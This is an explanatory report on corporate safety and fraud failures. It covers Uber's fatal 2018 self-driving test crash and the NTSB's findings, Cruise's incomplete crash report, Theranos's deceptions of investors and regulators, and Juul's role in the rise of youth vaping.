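Volvo had built one such safeguard into the XC90, a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision, and brake automatically. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the computer was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's.

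Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo had an interest in the outcome and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was traveling at about the 43 mph maximum for which the pedestrian feature was designed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. That car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

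After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on how to decide which system's braking command took priority. Volvo's system was running when Uber resumed testing nine months later. The conflict between the two systems was therefore real but solvable, and Uber had chosen to test on public roads before solving it.

Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Until the fall of 2017, one employee watched the road while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual the car did. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. That person now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object if the driver watched television.

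The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone throughout the trip. The operator told investigators that the tablet had been the distraction, but its records showed no interaction at that point. While the car was moving, the operator looked down toward the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The last look began about six seconds before the crash and ended about one second before it.

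This was a serious breach of Uber's rules, but it was predictable. People become worse at watching an automated system as its failures become rarer, which psychologists call automation complacency. The operator had already completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving. An earlier version of the software that failed more often might have kept the operator more alert.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, so Uber could catch this behavior. Supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers knew that operators were using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules called for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

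The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. The group had no full policy on fatigue and followed its drug-testing policy only sporadically. The operator never took a drug test, even after the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had affected the operator, but it treated the missed tests as a sign of how Uber handled its own rules.

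Each decision had an explanation, but together they left the car dependent on one person's attention, which Uber did little to check. Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, had emailed executives days before the crash to warn them about the testing program.

### How the NTSB divided responsibility

The NTSB found that the "probable cause" was that the operator, distracted by a phone, failed to watch the road. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency. It attributed all three failures to inadequacies in Uber's safety culture, the attitudes and practices that shape how an organization manages risk. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

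The NTSB gave no percentages, and it does not decide fault or legal liability. The order of its list of causes is not a ranking of guilt, though it is easy to misread as one. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, so the operator's distraction was a cause in the ordinary sense. But the NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and said Uber's safety culture had contributed to it. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company.

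Herzberg's blood methamphetamine level strongly indicated impairment, and signs on the median prohibited crossing. The median also had decorative brick that looked like a path to the road. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash.

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. After California revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, which let companies test with a person inside without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan. Uber later obtained a California permit. The episode still shows that a company can respond to stricter rules by testing somewhere else, much as Uber had opened in Portland's suburbs before entering the city.

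### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and limited its cars to 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

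After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and had the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was testing at 25 mph, which is easier than driving on Tempe's 45 mph roads. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

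Uber set up a safety department separate from the engineers and test managers, led by people with long experience in the field. Any employee could now ask to stop testing over a safety concern. The NTSB welcomed these changes but called them a beginning, since Uber expected its full safety management system to take four or five years. Another developer bought the self-driving group before that period ended. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024.

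### Did the need for growth cause the crash?

The NTSB faulted Uber's safety culture and made no finding about its investors. The closest it came to a commercial motive was Uber's explanation that it used one operator per car so it could put more test cars on the road.

Journalists reported more direct pressure. Five days after the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber hoped to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. According to internal documents, its cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported an average of about 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The figures are not strictly comparable, since companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but Uber was clearly far behind. The newspaper also reported that managers wanted a trouble-free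 ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, who was due to visit in April.

In November 2018 Business Insider reported employees' claims that managers had wanted fewer "bad experiences", such as jerky movements, during that demonstration. If so, Uber had a second reason to avoid hard braking, besides the danger of false alarms. These claims depend heavily on unnamed employees, and the NTSB reported only the concern about false alarms.

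These reports make it plausible that deadlines encouraged Uber to accept thinner safety margins, but they don't show that venture investors set the deadlines. Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo, and a company with any kind of funding might have hurried in that position. Investors' money paid for Uber's large test fleet long before the technology earned anything, but Alphabet's profits did the same for Waymo.

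The timing also weakens the idea that Kalanick was the main problem. Uber moved to a single operator in September and October 2017, just after Khosrowshahi took over. Kalanick had built the group and its culture, and Khosrowshahi may not have known much about its testing by then. But replacing the founder did not by itself make the testing safe, and Uber made its major reforms only after the fatal crash.

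### Cruise, a developer owned by a carmaker

A later crash partly tests whether venture funding was necessary for this kind of failure, because it involved Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

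Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. The company played video of the crash for officials the next day, but California's motor vehicle department said it had not seen that part, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it, though internet problems interrupted the video at some meetings. The firm found no evidence that the company's leaders intended to deceive officials. In November 2024, Cruise nevertheless admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

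Cruise shows that a developer can fail to be open with regulators even when its main owner is an established carmaker. But it is a poor comparison for judging the effect of venture capital, because it had begun as a venture-backed startup, was still run by a co-founder, had raised billions of dollars from outside investors after General Motors bought it, and was racing Waymo.

Uber made its worst decisions before the Tempe crash and then gave investigators extensive data, whereas Cruise made its most damaging mistakes after its crash, when it withheld the fact that regulators most needed to know. In that respect, Cruise's conduct was more like Uber's use of Greyball than Uber's handling of the Tempe crash.

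### The unanswered call for mandatory safety reports

When the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, federal rules did not require developers to show that their road tests were safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, invited developers to publish a "safety self-assessment" covering twelve topics. Sixteen companies had done so, though 62 held permits to test in California alone. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA did not evaluate them.

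The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the reports mandatory and to evaluate whether each company's safeguards, including its methods for keeping operators attentive, were adequate. NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers running similar tests.

NHTSA (2020) refused in a March 2020 letter, replying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to improve transparency and safety. The first point has some merit, because a regulator can't easily grade software when nobody has settled on a good test. But an official could have found many of Uber's failures without such a test, by reading a safety plan and asking who was reviewing the video of the operators, or why Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic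 emergency braking.

The recommendations were still open more than six years later. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, rates NHTSA's response to both as "unacceptable" and lists Arizona's response to similar proposals as still awaited. Some states did act. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018 and told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance asked for either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator.

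Congress has considered a related requirement. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, would have manufacturers submit to NHTSA a "safety case", a documented argument that a driving system is safe. Smart Cities Dive reported that manufacturers could certify these themselves, which would leave out much of the independent evaluation the NTSB wanted. The bill would also prevent states from banning the sale of a system whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that it was still unclear whether the full committee would agree on it.

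NHTSA has begun work on standards for the cars themselves. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said it would identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and develop tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He aimed to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026), the US Department of Transportation also promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles.

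Such standards could answer NHTSA's old objection that nobody knew how to measure safety. But a test of how well a finished car drives would not necessarily have helped in Tempe, where Uber already knew its software was unfinished. The NTSB wanted an outsider to check how the company protected the public while it was still finding the software's faults.

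## Theranos and the investors who did not check its claims

Theranos, a California blood-testing company, sold an unfinished product to patients and told investors that it worked, whereas Uber knew its self-driving software was unfinished and put an employee in the car to watch it. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who was in a relationship with her, joined in 2009 and became president and chief operating officer. A 2014 funding round valued the company at $9 billion, according to BioPharma Dive.

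Juries later convicted both Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors, so this case involved lying about a product rather than defying a rule or reducing a safety margin. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in *USA v. Holmes* (2025), which contains much of the public evidence. The judges amended the opinion that December to add that there was "ample evidence" against Balwani (Atkins, 2025, *Full 9th Circ. Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec Balwani's Appeal*).

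### What Theranos had

Holmes promised fast, accurate and cheap tests from a drop of blood. A worker would prick the patient's finger and collect the blood in a tiny tube called a nanotainer, and a machine small enough for a desk would analyze it. Theranos developed about 300 tests for such small samples, but only 12 of them ever ran on the Edison, the only one of its own machines that the company used on patients. A more ambitious machine, the miniLab, never got past development.

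*Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022) reports that Theranos's Edison device could do only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance. Cholesterol tests, blood counts and most other common tests need different methods, so Theranos ran them on machines from other manufacturers. Its engineers modified some of these machines to accept finger-prick samples and left others as they were. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Edison handled only about 10% of the company's testing.

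Small samples cause problems on any machine. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, testified that red blood cells burst more often in blood taken from a finger than in blood taken from a vein. The burst cells leak their contents into the sample, which can distort many kinds of measurement.

The 12 Edison tests were not reliable either. Tyler Shultz, a former employee, said that in one experiment the Edison detected 65% of samples known to be positive for syphilis on the first run and 80% on the second. Theranos claimed 95% in its official report on the test. At 65%, 35 of every 100 infected people would have received a false negative, rather than the five implied by the report.

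### Staged demonstrations

Theranos invited investors and other important guests to watch demonstrations of its technology. Employees took a guest's blood and led the guest to believe that an Edison or miniLab machine in the room was analyzing it. The machine was only running a "null protocol" that made it look busy, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' equipment.

Several investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to think Theranos used only its own machines. The demonstrations made that easier to believe, but even an honest demonstration would have proved little, because a guest can't tell whether a plausible cholesterol figure is right without another laboratory's result to compare.

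### The money

Theranos's finances were as far from its claims as its technology was.

| What investors heard | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| The Department of Defense had already brought in $200 million of revenue | No revenue in 2012 or 2013, and losses of $57 million and $92 million |
| More than $100 million of revenue in 2014 | A little more than $100,000 |
| A projected profit of $230 million by the end of 2015 | $1,944,948 of total income reported to the tax authority in 2015 |

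The figures for 2014 come from the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*, which summarizes the fraud charges the agency brought in 2018. The other figures come from trial evidence that the Ninth Circuit describes.

The last row is the most striking, but Theranos's claims about money it had already earned are stronger evidence of fraud. The last row involves a projection, and investors should expect startups' projections to sometimes be wildly optimistic. It also compares a profit with total income, which a company reports before deducting most of its costs, so the true gap was wider. The $200 million from the Department of Defense was a claim about past earnings. According to RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the SEC alleged that Holmes also told a potential investor in 2015 that revenue for 2014 was $108 million. Because 2014 was already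 over, that figure could not have been an honest forecast.

Theranos was also close to running out of cash. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that it had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. At that rate, the money would last less than two months. The company had started selling tests in Walgreens drugstores that fall and was offering new shares to investors.

### The borrowed logos

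Investors who could not judge the science themselves relied on drug companies to judge it. Theranos gave these investors reports with favorable conclusions about its device, bearing the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough. Holmes admitted that she had added the logos herself. Representatives of the drug companies testified that the companies had neither independently validated the technology nor allowed Theranos to use their logos.

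Pfizer had been suspicious for years. Its representative testified that he found Theranos's answers to his technical questions "oblique, deflective, or evasive", and that the two companies did no meaningful business after 2008. But Pfizer had no duty to publish its doubts, and investors who saw its logo on a report assumed that the company approved of the device.

Investors also believed that the military was using the technology. General James Mattis testified that the military never used it to treat anyone on the battlefield or flew it on a medical evacuation helicopter. The Department of Defense had used it in a study of burn patients, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

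Holmes did not always have to lie outright about the military's use of Theranos devices. Bryan Tolbert, an investor, testified that she had said on a call in December 2013 that the devices were in use on helicopters. A recording of the call shows that she instead said Theranos had done "a lot of work for special operations command" and had built a system suitable for remote areas. The judges treated Tolbert's testimony as an honest mistake. An investor who wanted to believe the story could infer more than Holmes had said, which is a good reason to get important claims in writing.

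### Walgreens goes ahead

Walgreens had more opportunity than most investors to check Theranos's claims, because it was going to offer the service in its own stores. It became a partner in 2010 and signed a contract for testing centers in 2012. The first center opened in September 2013 after repeated delays.

Holmes had emailed Walgreens the reports with the added logos and described them as independent validation by the drug companies. The SEC also alleged that Theranos never told Walgreens it was using other manufacturers' equipment for most of its tests. Walgreens was therefore a victim of the fraud, but in the three years before the launch it could have called Pfizer or sent blood from the same volunteers to both Theranos and an ordinary laboratory.

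People inside Theranos knew the product was not ready. Surekha Gangakhedkar, who managed test development, urged Holmes to postpone the launch because the newest Edisons were still unreliable. According to Gangakhedkar's later testimony, Holmes replied that she had promised to deliver to customers and had little choice. Gangakhedkar resigned that September.

After the launch, Walgreens could see that workers in its own stores were taking a large share of the blood with an ordinary needle in the arm, the procedure Theranos was supposed to replace. Partly for this reason, Walgreens reduced the number of stores that would offer the tests, while Holmes and Balwani told investors the partnership was growing. Walgreens still hosted 43 of Theranos's 45 collection centers in the spring of 2016. Parloff (2016), in *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public*, wrote that Walgreens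 would already have ended the relationship if its contract had let it.

### The board and the secrets

The board was full of prominent people, including Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Dick Kovacevich, the former head of the bank Wells Fargo (Fortune, 2016). Neither had the training to judge a blood test, and neither did Balwani, who oversaw the patient laboratory and came from the software business.

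A board of pathologists might have asked better questions, but it would have had trouble acting on the answers. Holmes and Balwani were the only members of the board's executive committee. Holmes also still owned more than half of the stock in 2016, so the other shareholders could not have outvoted her and forced her out, as Uber's investors were able to do with Travis Kalanick.

Theranos said very little about how its tests worked. Holmes defended this at her trial as protection of trade secrets, which only partly justifies it. A small company that has found a way to make a commercial analyzer accept a drop of blood might reasonably fear that the analyzer's manufacturer would copy it. But companies routinely show secrets to investors and partners who sign confidentiality agreements, and people can check whether a machine's results are accurate without knowing how it works. Protecting inventions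 was also little reason to hide that Theranos bought most of its machines from other companies.

### The regulatory gap

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a testing device before its maker can sell it. For many years, however, it generally did not require this review for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies and inspects laboratories, but it mostly looks at how they operate and does not approve each new test beforehand. Theranos analyzed patients' blood in its own laboratories, so it could claim that its tests did not need approval from either agency before use.

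According to the SEC's complaint, the FDA met with Holmes and wrote to Theranos in late 2013 and throughout 2014, saying that it did not consider the company's finger-prick tests to be laboratory-developed tests and that Theranos needed clearance or approval. Theranos nevertheless kept selling them until the fall of 2015, when an FDA inspector called the nanotainer an "uncleared medical device" and the company stopped using finger pricks for all but one test. Theranos could point to the gap in the rules for laboratory-developed tests, but slow enforcement probably did more to keep it in business.

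CMS had its own check, proficiency testing. Several times a year, an outside organization sends a laboratory samples whose contents only the organization knows, and compares the results with those of other laboratories. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos analyzed these samples on commercial machines while it ran patients' samples on its own machines. Passing the test therefore did not show whether the Edison was accurate. Pandori saw large differences in the results when both kinds of machine tested the same samples.

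### The inspection of the Newark laboratory

CMS inspectors arrived at the company's laboratory in Newark, California, in September 2015, after a complaint from Erika Cheung, who had worked there. They returned in November. Theranos later called the inspection a "scheduled survey", but the Ninth Circuit describes it as unannounced. The laboratory was running about 890,000 tests a year.

Quality control was one of the main problems. Before testing patients, a laboratory runs a sample with a known value through the machine, and the check typically fails if the result is more than two standard deviations from that value. A working machine should fail about 5% of checks by chance. In October 2014, the Edison failed 29% of its checks under Theranos's own limits, and the company kept using the machines. In February 2015, a test for a hormone that affects testosterone levels failed 87% of its checks,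 according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*.

The Edison also gave inconsistent results when it measured the same sample repeatedly. Laboratories measure this inconsistency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by their average. McGinn puts the usual limit at about 10%, but the figures Theranos sent CMS for the Edison ran from 18.7% to 63.8%. If a patient's true level is 100 and the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of results fall between 90 and 110 when the coefficient is 10%, but between 36 and 164 when it is 63.8%.

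CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company from March of that year, gives a detailed picture of the laboratory and of Theranos's attempts to satisfy the agency:

- Theranos had no quality-control procedure for the Edison until May 15, 2014, eight months after the Walgreens launch. It had run some checks before then but could not show what rules it followed.
- It began running one hormone test on patients in July 2014. The laboratory director approved the report showing that the test worked in September 2015, shortly before the inspectors came.
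- At least one employee lacked the qualifications to run complex tests. Theranos replied that this person did not count as testing personnel, though the job description included testing duties.
- During the inspection, the company's protocol generally allowed a coefficient of variation of up to 15%. The version it submitted afterward allowed 20%, with no explanation.

CMS rejected the company's reply as neither credible nor adequately documented. Several of the exhibits it cited were empty or missing.

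CMS concluded that failures in hematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of more than 17,000 inspected laboratories had a deficiency in that category. KQED reported that The Wall Street Journal had traced the jeopardy finding to a clotting test. Theranos gave 81 patients results from this test between April and September 2015 despite erratic quality checks. Doctors use the test to set doses of blood thinners such as warfarin, and a wrong dose can cause a dangerous clot or bleeding.

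CMS's letter shows that Theranos ran this test on a standard Siemens machine, not on its Edison. The finding that alarmed regulators most was about a carelessly run laboratory, and it would have been just as serious if the company had never invented anything.

### Theranos's reply and the voided results

Theranos stressed in January 2016 that the jeopardy finding covered only hematology. It added that its Arizona laboratory, which the CMS report had not criticized, was now processing more than 90% of its tests. Theranos meant this to be reassuring, but the Arizona laboratory used only conventional machines and blood drawn from the arm, so the company was in effect saying that it had almost stopped using its own technology.

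Theranos also noted that CMS had not found that it cheated on proficiency tests or manipulated data to make the Edison look better. When the full inspection report came out in March, a spokeswoman admitted to past mistakes in Newark. She said the company had "no reason to believe" that the mistakes had affected patients' health, according to KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*.

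Within about two months, Theranos voided every patient result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director hired to respond to CMS, had reviewed the quality-control data and concluded that every Edison result might have affected a patient. He told Holmes that the machines seemed not to have worked "from the very beginning". She blamed the way the laboratory had been run rather than the device.

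A voided result is one the laboratory can no longer vouch for, though it may be correct. Holmes's lawyers argued that Theranos had acted out of caution. But the company had sold these results to people making medical decisions, and it could not say which were correct. In July 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate. FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* quotes the agency's description of a "global and long-term failure" of quality control.

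### The Mount Sinai study

While Theranos was still widely admired, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai compared its tests with those of Quest and LabCorp, the two largest American testing companies. They had hoped to use Theranos's technology because small samples would make frequent testing easier.

For *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues recruited 60 healthy people in Phoenix, Arizona, and tested them over five days in July 2015. Each person gave blood four times within six and a half hours. Nurses or technicians drew the first and last samples from the arm and divided them between Quest and LabCorp. In between, the volunteers went to two retail outlets for Theranos finger pricks. The researchers compared 22 common measurements, including cholesterol and blood cell counts.

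| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the company's own normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Missing results | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Theranos's odds of reporting an abnormal result were 1.6 times those of the other two. A false abnormal result can lead to more tests and doctor's visits, and sometimes to treatment for a disease the patient does not have.

The cholesterol results differed most consistently. At a total cholesterol of 200 milligrams per deciliter, Quest and LabCorp agreed to within about 2%, while Theranos's result was 9.3% lower, or roughly 181. At a level of 45 for HDL, the "good" cholesterol, Theranos's result was about 12.9% too low, or about 39. Under the guidelines the researchers cite, HDL below 40 is a major risk factor for heart disease, so this error could put a healthy person in a higher-risk group. The error in total cholesterol would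 make the same person's result look better than it should.

Theranos wrote to the researchers disputing the study's validity, according to BioPharma Dive. One limitation of the study is that each Theranos sample produced only one set of results, so the researchers could not separate random error in its machines from real changes in a person's blood. Most results agreed reasonably well. Significant differences appeared in 15 of the 22 measurements, but some of those were between Quest and LabCorp.

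The study mostly measured the results of collecting blood from fingers and analyzing it on other companies' machines, which was the service patients were buying. The researchers did not know which machines Theranos used, but the Edison could run only immunoassays, and blood counts and cholesterol tests are not immunoassays.

### Harm to patients

Investors lost money at Theranos, but patients also risked being misdiagnosed. One woman testified that a Theranos test indicated she had HIV. Two later tests showed that she did not. Another testified that a test gave her incorrect results about her pregnancy.

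Theranos never ran HIV tests on its own machines, although prosecutors believed it had when they drew up the charges. The false HIV result came from conventional equipment, as did the clotting results that alarmed CMS. A failed device kept off the market would have hurt only investors, but Theranos harmed or endangered patients because it opened to the public with a laboratory that did not follow basic procedures on any of its machines.

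Two cases can't show how common such errors were, and good laboratories also produce false positives. The full harm is hard to measure because a person who received a falsely normal result may never have found out. But many people were exposed to the risk. McGinn reports that 75,217 customers in Arizona alone later received refunds.

### Was this a failure of venture capital?

A common defense of the venture industry is that Theranos did not really fool it. Many specialist health care funds declined to invest, and wealthy families supplied much of the later money, so on this view only the amateurs failed to do their job.

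The defense is partly right, because someone who knew how medical companies normally prove their claims would have noticed the lack of published, independent studies. But a refusal protects only the fund that refuses. A private company does not have to reveal who turned it down, so the next investor may never learn that a specialist had doubts. Suppose each investor independently has a 90% chance of spotting the problem. If the company approaches 30 of them, there is a 96% chance that at least one will miss it, and the company can then raise its money from whoever was easiest to convince.

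Theranos also fooled some careful investors. Partner Fund Management, a San Francisco investment firm, spent two months on due diligence before it invested $96.1 million in February 2014. It later sued, accusing Holmes and Balwani of lying to it. Several conditions that helped Theranos are common in venture-backed companies, whoever their shareholders are, including a founder with voting control, few published accounts and a constant need for new funding.

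Still, the timing suggests that Holmes's own conduct mattered more than pressure from investors. Before June 2008, when Theranos was far smaller, it gave an early device to terminally ill cancer patients in a pilot study for Pfizer. Ana Arriola, its chief design architect, asked Holmes to pause the study until the device was reliable, and Holmes refused. Pfizer found the company evasive in the same period. The large investments of 2013 and 2014 let Theranos stay open and sell far more tests, but by then the company already had a habit of pressing ahead and hiding problems.

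### What a competent check would have required

The investors who testified had asked for information and received plenty of it: financial projections, reports with familiar logos, demonstrations and conversations with Holmes. Nearly all of it came from Theranos. The investors needed evidence that Holmes and Balwani did not control, because the company could invent more documents as easily as the first ones.

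| Claim | How an investor could have checked it |
|---|---|
| Drug companies had validated the device | Call the scientists at Pfizer whose work the report supposedly described |
| The military was a large customer | Ask to see the contracts and confirm them with the Department of Defense |
| Revenue was more than $100 million | Require audited accounts, or match contracts to bank statements |
| Theranos ran tests on its own machines | Get a list of every test and the machine that ran it, then inspect the laboratory |
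| The results were accurate | Send blood from the same people to Theranos and an established laboratory |
| Regulators were satisfied | Read all letters from the FDA and CMS |

Some of these checks would have been harder than they look. Pfizer might have refused to discuss a former partner. A blood comparison limited to common tests would have missed the Edison, as the Mount Sinai study did, so the investor would have needed to include some of the 12 tests that ran on the device. An expert would also have had to interview the laboratory directors without Holmes or Balwani present.

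Checking Theranos's claims would have cost little compared with the sums at stake, although the company might have refused to be checked and taken money from a less demanding investor. Kidd and colleagues collected blood samples from 60 people in five days, without the company's cooperation or access to its secrets. From September 2013, an investor could also have ordered a few tests at a Walgreens that offered the service and seen whether the worker used a needle to draw the blood.

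## Juul's growth and the rise in youth vaping

Juul's e-cigarette worked, unlike the Theranos blood test. It delivered nicotine about as well as a cigarette, which made it useful to smokers who wanted to quit and risky for teenagers who had never smoked. Juul Labs, a San Francisco company co-founded by Adam Bowen and James Monsees, began selling it in 2015. By the end of 2018 it had 76% of the American e-cigarette market, according to *Investigating the Attitudes of Adolescents and Young Adults Towards JUUL*. Vaping among high school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019.

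### Why it suited both smokers and teenagers

An e-cigarette heats a nicotine liquid into an aerosol that the user inhales. Juul sold its liquid in small sealed pods that fit into a device shaped like a USB drive. The liquid contained nicotine salts, which irritate the throat less than the free-base nicotine in other e-cigarettes, so people can comfortably inhale more nicotine. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of Juul's main opponents, reports in its fact sheet *FDA Authorization of JUUL is A Threat to Kids* (2026) that Juul has said one of its 5% pods holds as much nicotine as a pack of 20 cigarettes.

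The FDA, which regulates tobacco, uses the term "abuse liability" for a product's ability to keep people using it and make them dependent. Smokers find a product with low abuse liability a poor substitute for cigarettes. The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), its scientific assessment of Juul, found that experienced users took in about as much nicotine as they had from cigarettes and were likely to be about as addicted. Their nicotine exposure was not measurably different with the 3% pod than with the 5% pod.

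Most of the harm from smoking comes from the smoke rather than the nicotine. Smokers who used only Juul for six days had about the same drop in markers of toxic chemicals as smokers who stopped. The FDA estimated the added lifetime cancer risk from Juul at less than 5% of that from a standard research cigarette. But smokers get the full benefit only if they give up cigarettes completely, and teenagers who would never have smoked don't benefit at all.

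The product also attracted teenagers because it was easy to hide at school and came in flavors such as mango, mint, crème brûlée and cucumber. In a national survey from 2016 and 2017, 93% of young people who had ever vaped said their first e-cigarette was flavored, compared with 55% of adults aged 25 and over.

### On sale before any federal review

Juul's 2015 launch campaign, "Vaporized", included billboards in Times Square, YouTube videos, advertisements in Vice magazine, parties and a tour to hand out samples. The advertisements used bright colors and showed young people dancing with the device.

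No federal agency had reviewed the product. A 2009 law requires companies to get FDA authorization before selling a new tobacco product, but the FDA did not extend that law to e-cigarettes until 2016. It then let existing products stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, a policy that National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025) calls "deferred enforcement". Juul applied in July 2020, about five years after its launch and after youth vaping had peaked.

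Unlike Uber, Juul could therefore enter the market without defying a regulator. Its position was closer to that of Theranos, which used a gap in the rules for laboratory tests. The FDA (2024) pointed out that the law required every e-cigarette, including Juul's, to have authorization. By then Juul had been selling without authorization for nine years, mostly with the agency's knowledge and tolerance.

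### What the surveys measured

The main evidence on youth vaping comes from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which is given every year to American students in grades 6 through 12. Students count as current users if they vaped on at least one of the past 30 days.

| Year | High school students | Middle school students |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% |
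| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.7% |
| 2021 | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.5% |

Most of these figures appear in *Consumption of JUUL vs. Other E-Cigarette Brands among U.S. E-Cigarette Users*. The 2018 figures follow from the growth rates in *Vital Signs*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the 2024 figures come from the FDA's review. The 2021 figures are less comparable with the rest because the pandemic moved the survey from classrooms to the internet.

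In 2025, 5.2% of middle and high school students currently used e-cigarettes, according to the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* announcement. The combined figure for 2019 was about 20%, if each grade counts equally, so youth vaping had fallen by about three quarters. Comparing the 2025 figure with the 27.5% for high schools alone in 2019 would exaggerate the fall.

The definition of current use also doesn't distinguish a student who tried a friend's device once from one who vapes all day. In 2025, about 30% of high school students who vaped did so daily.

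### How much of the rise and fall was due to Juul

In 2019, 59.1% of high school students who vaped named Juul as their usual brand. That is about 16% of all high school students, roughly equal to the entire increase in vaping since 2017. Overall tobacco use among students also rose, and cigarette smoking did not change significantly between 2017 and 2018, so Juul was probably not just replacing cigarettes.

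Some students who used Juul would have vaped another brand if it had not existed. High school vaping had already reached 16% in 2015, the year Juul launched, before falling to 11.3% in 2016. Other companies sold flavored pods during the later increase. Juul probably caused a large part of that increase, but no one can calculate its exact share from the surveys.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the rise to the launch campaign alone. Youth vaping fell in the year after the Times Square billboards and rose sharply only when Juul's sales did. The campaign may have made the device fashionable among a small group whose social media posts later spread the trend, but the national figures can't separate that effect from the product's appeal.

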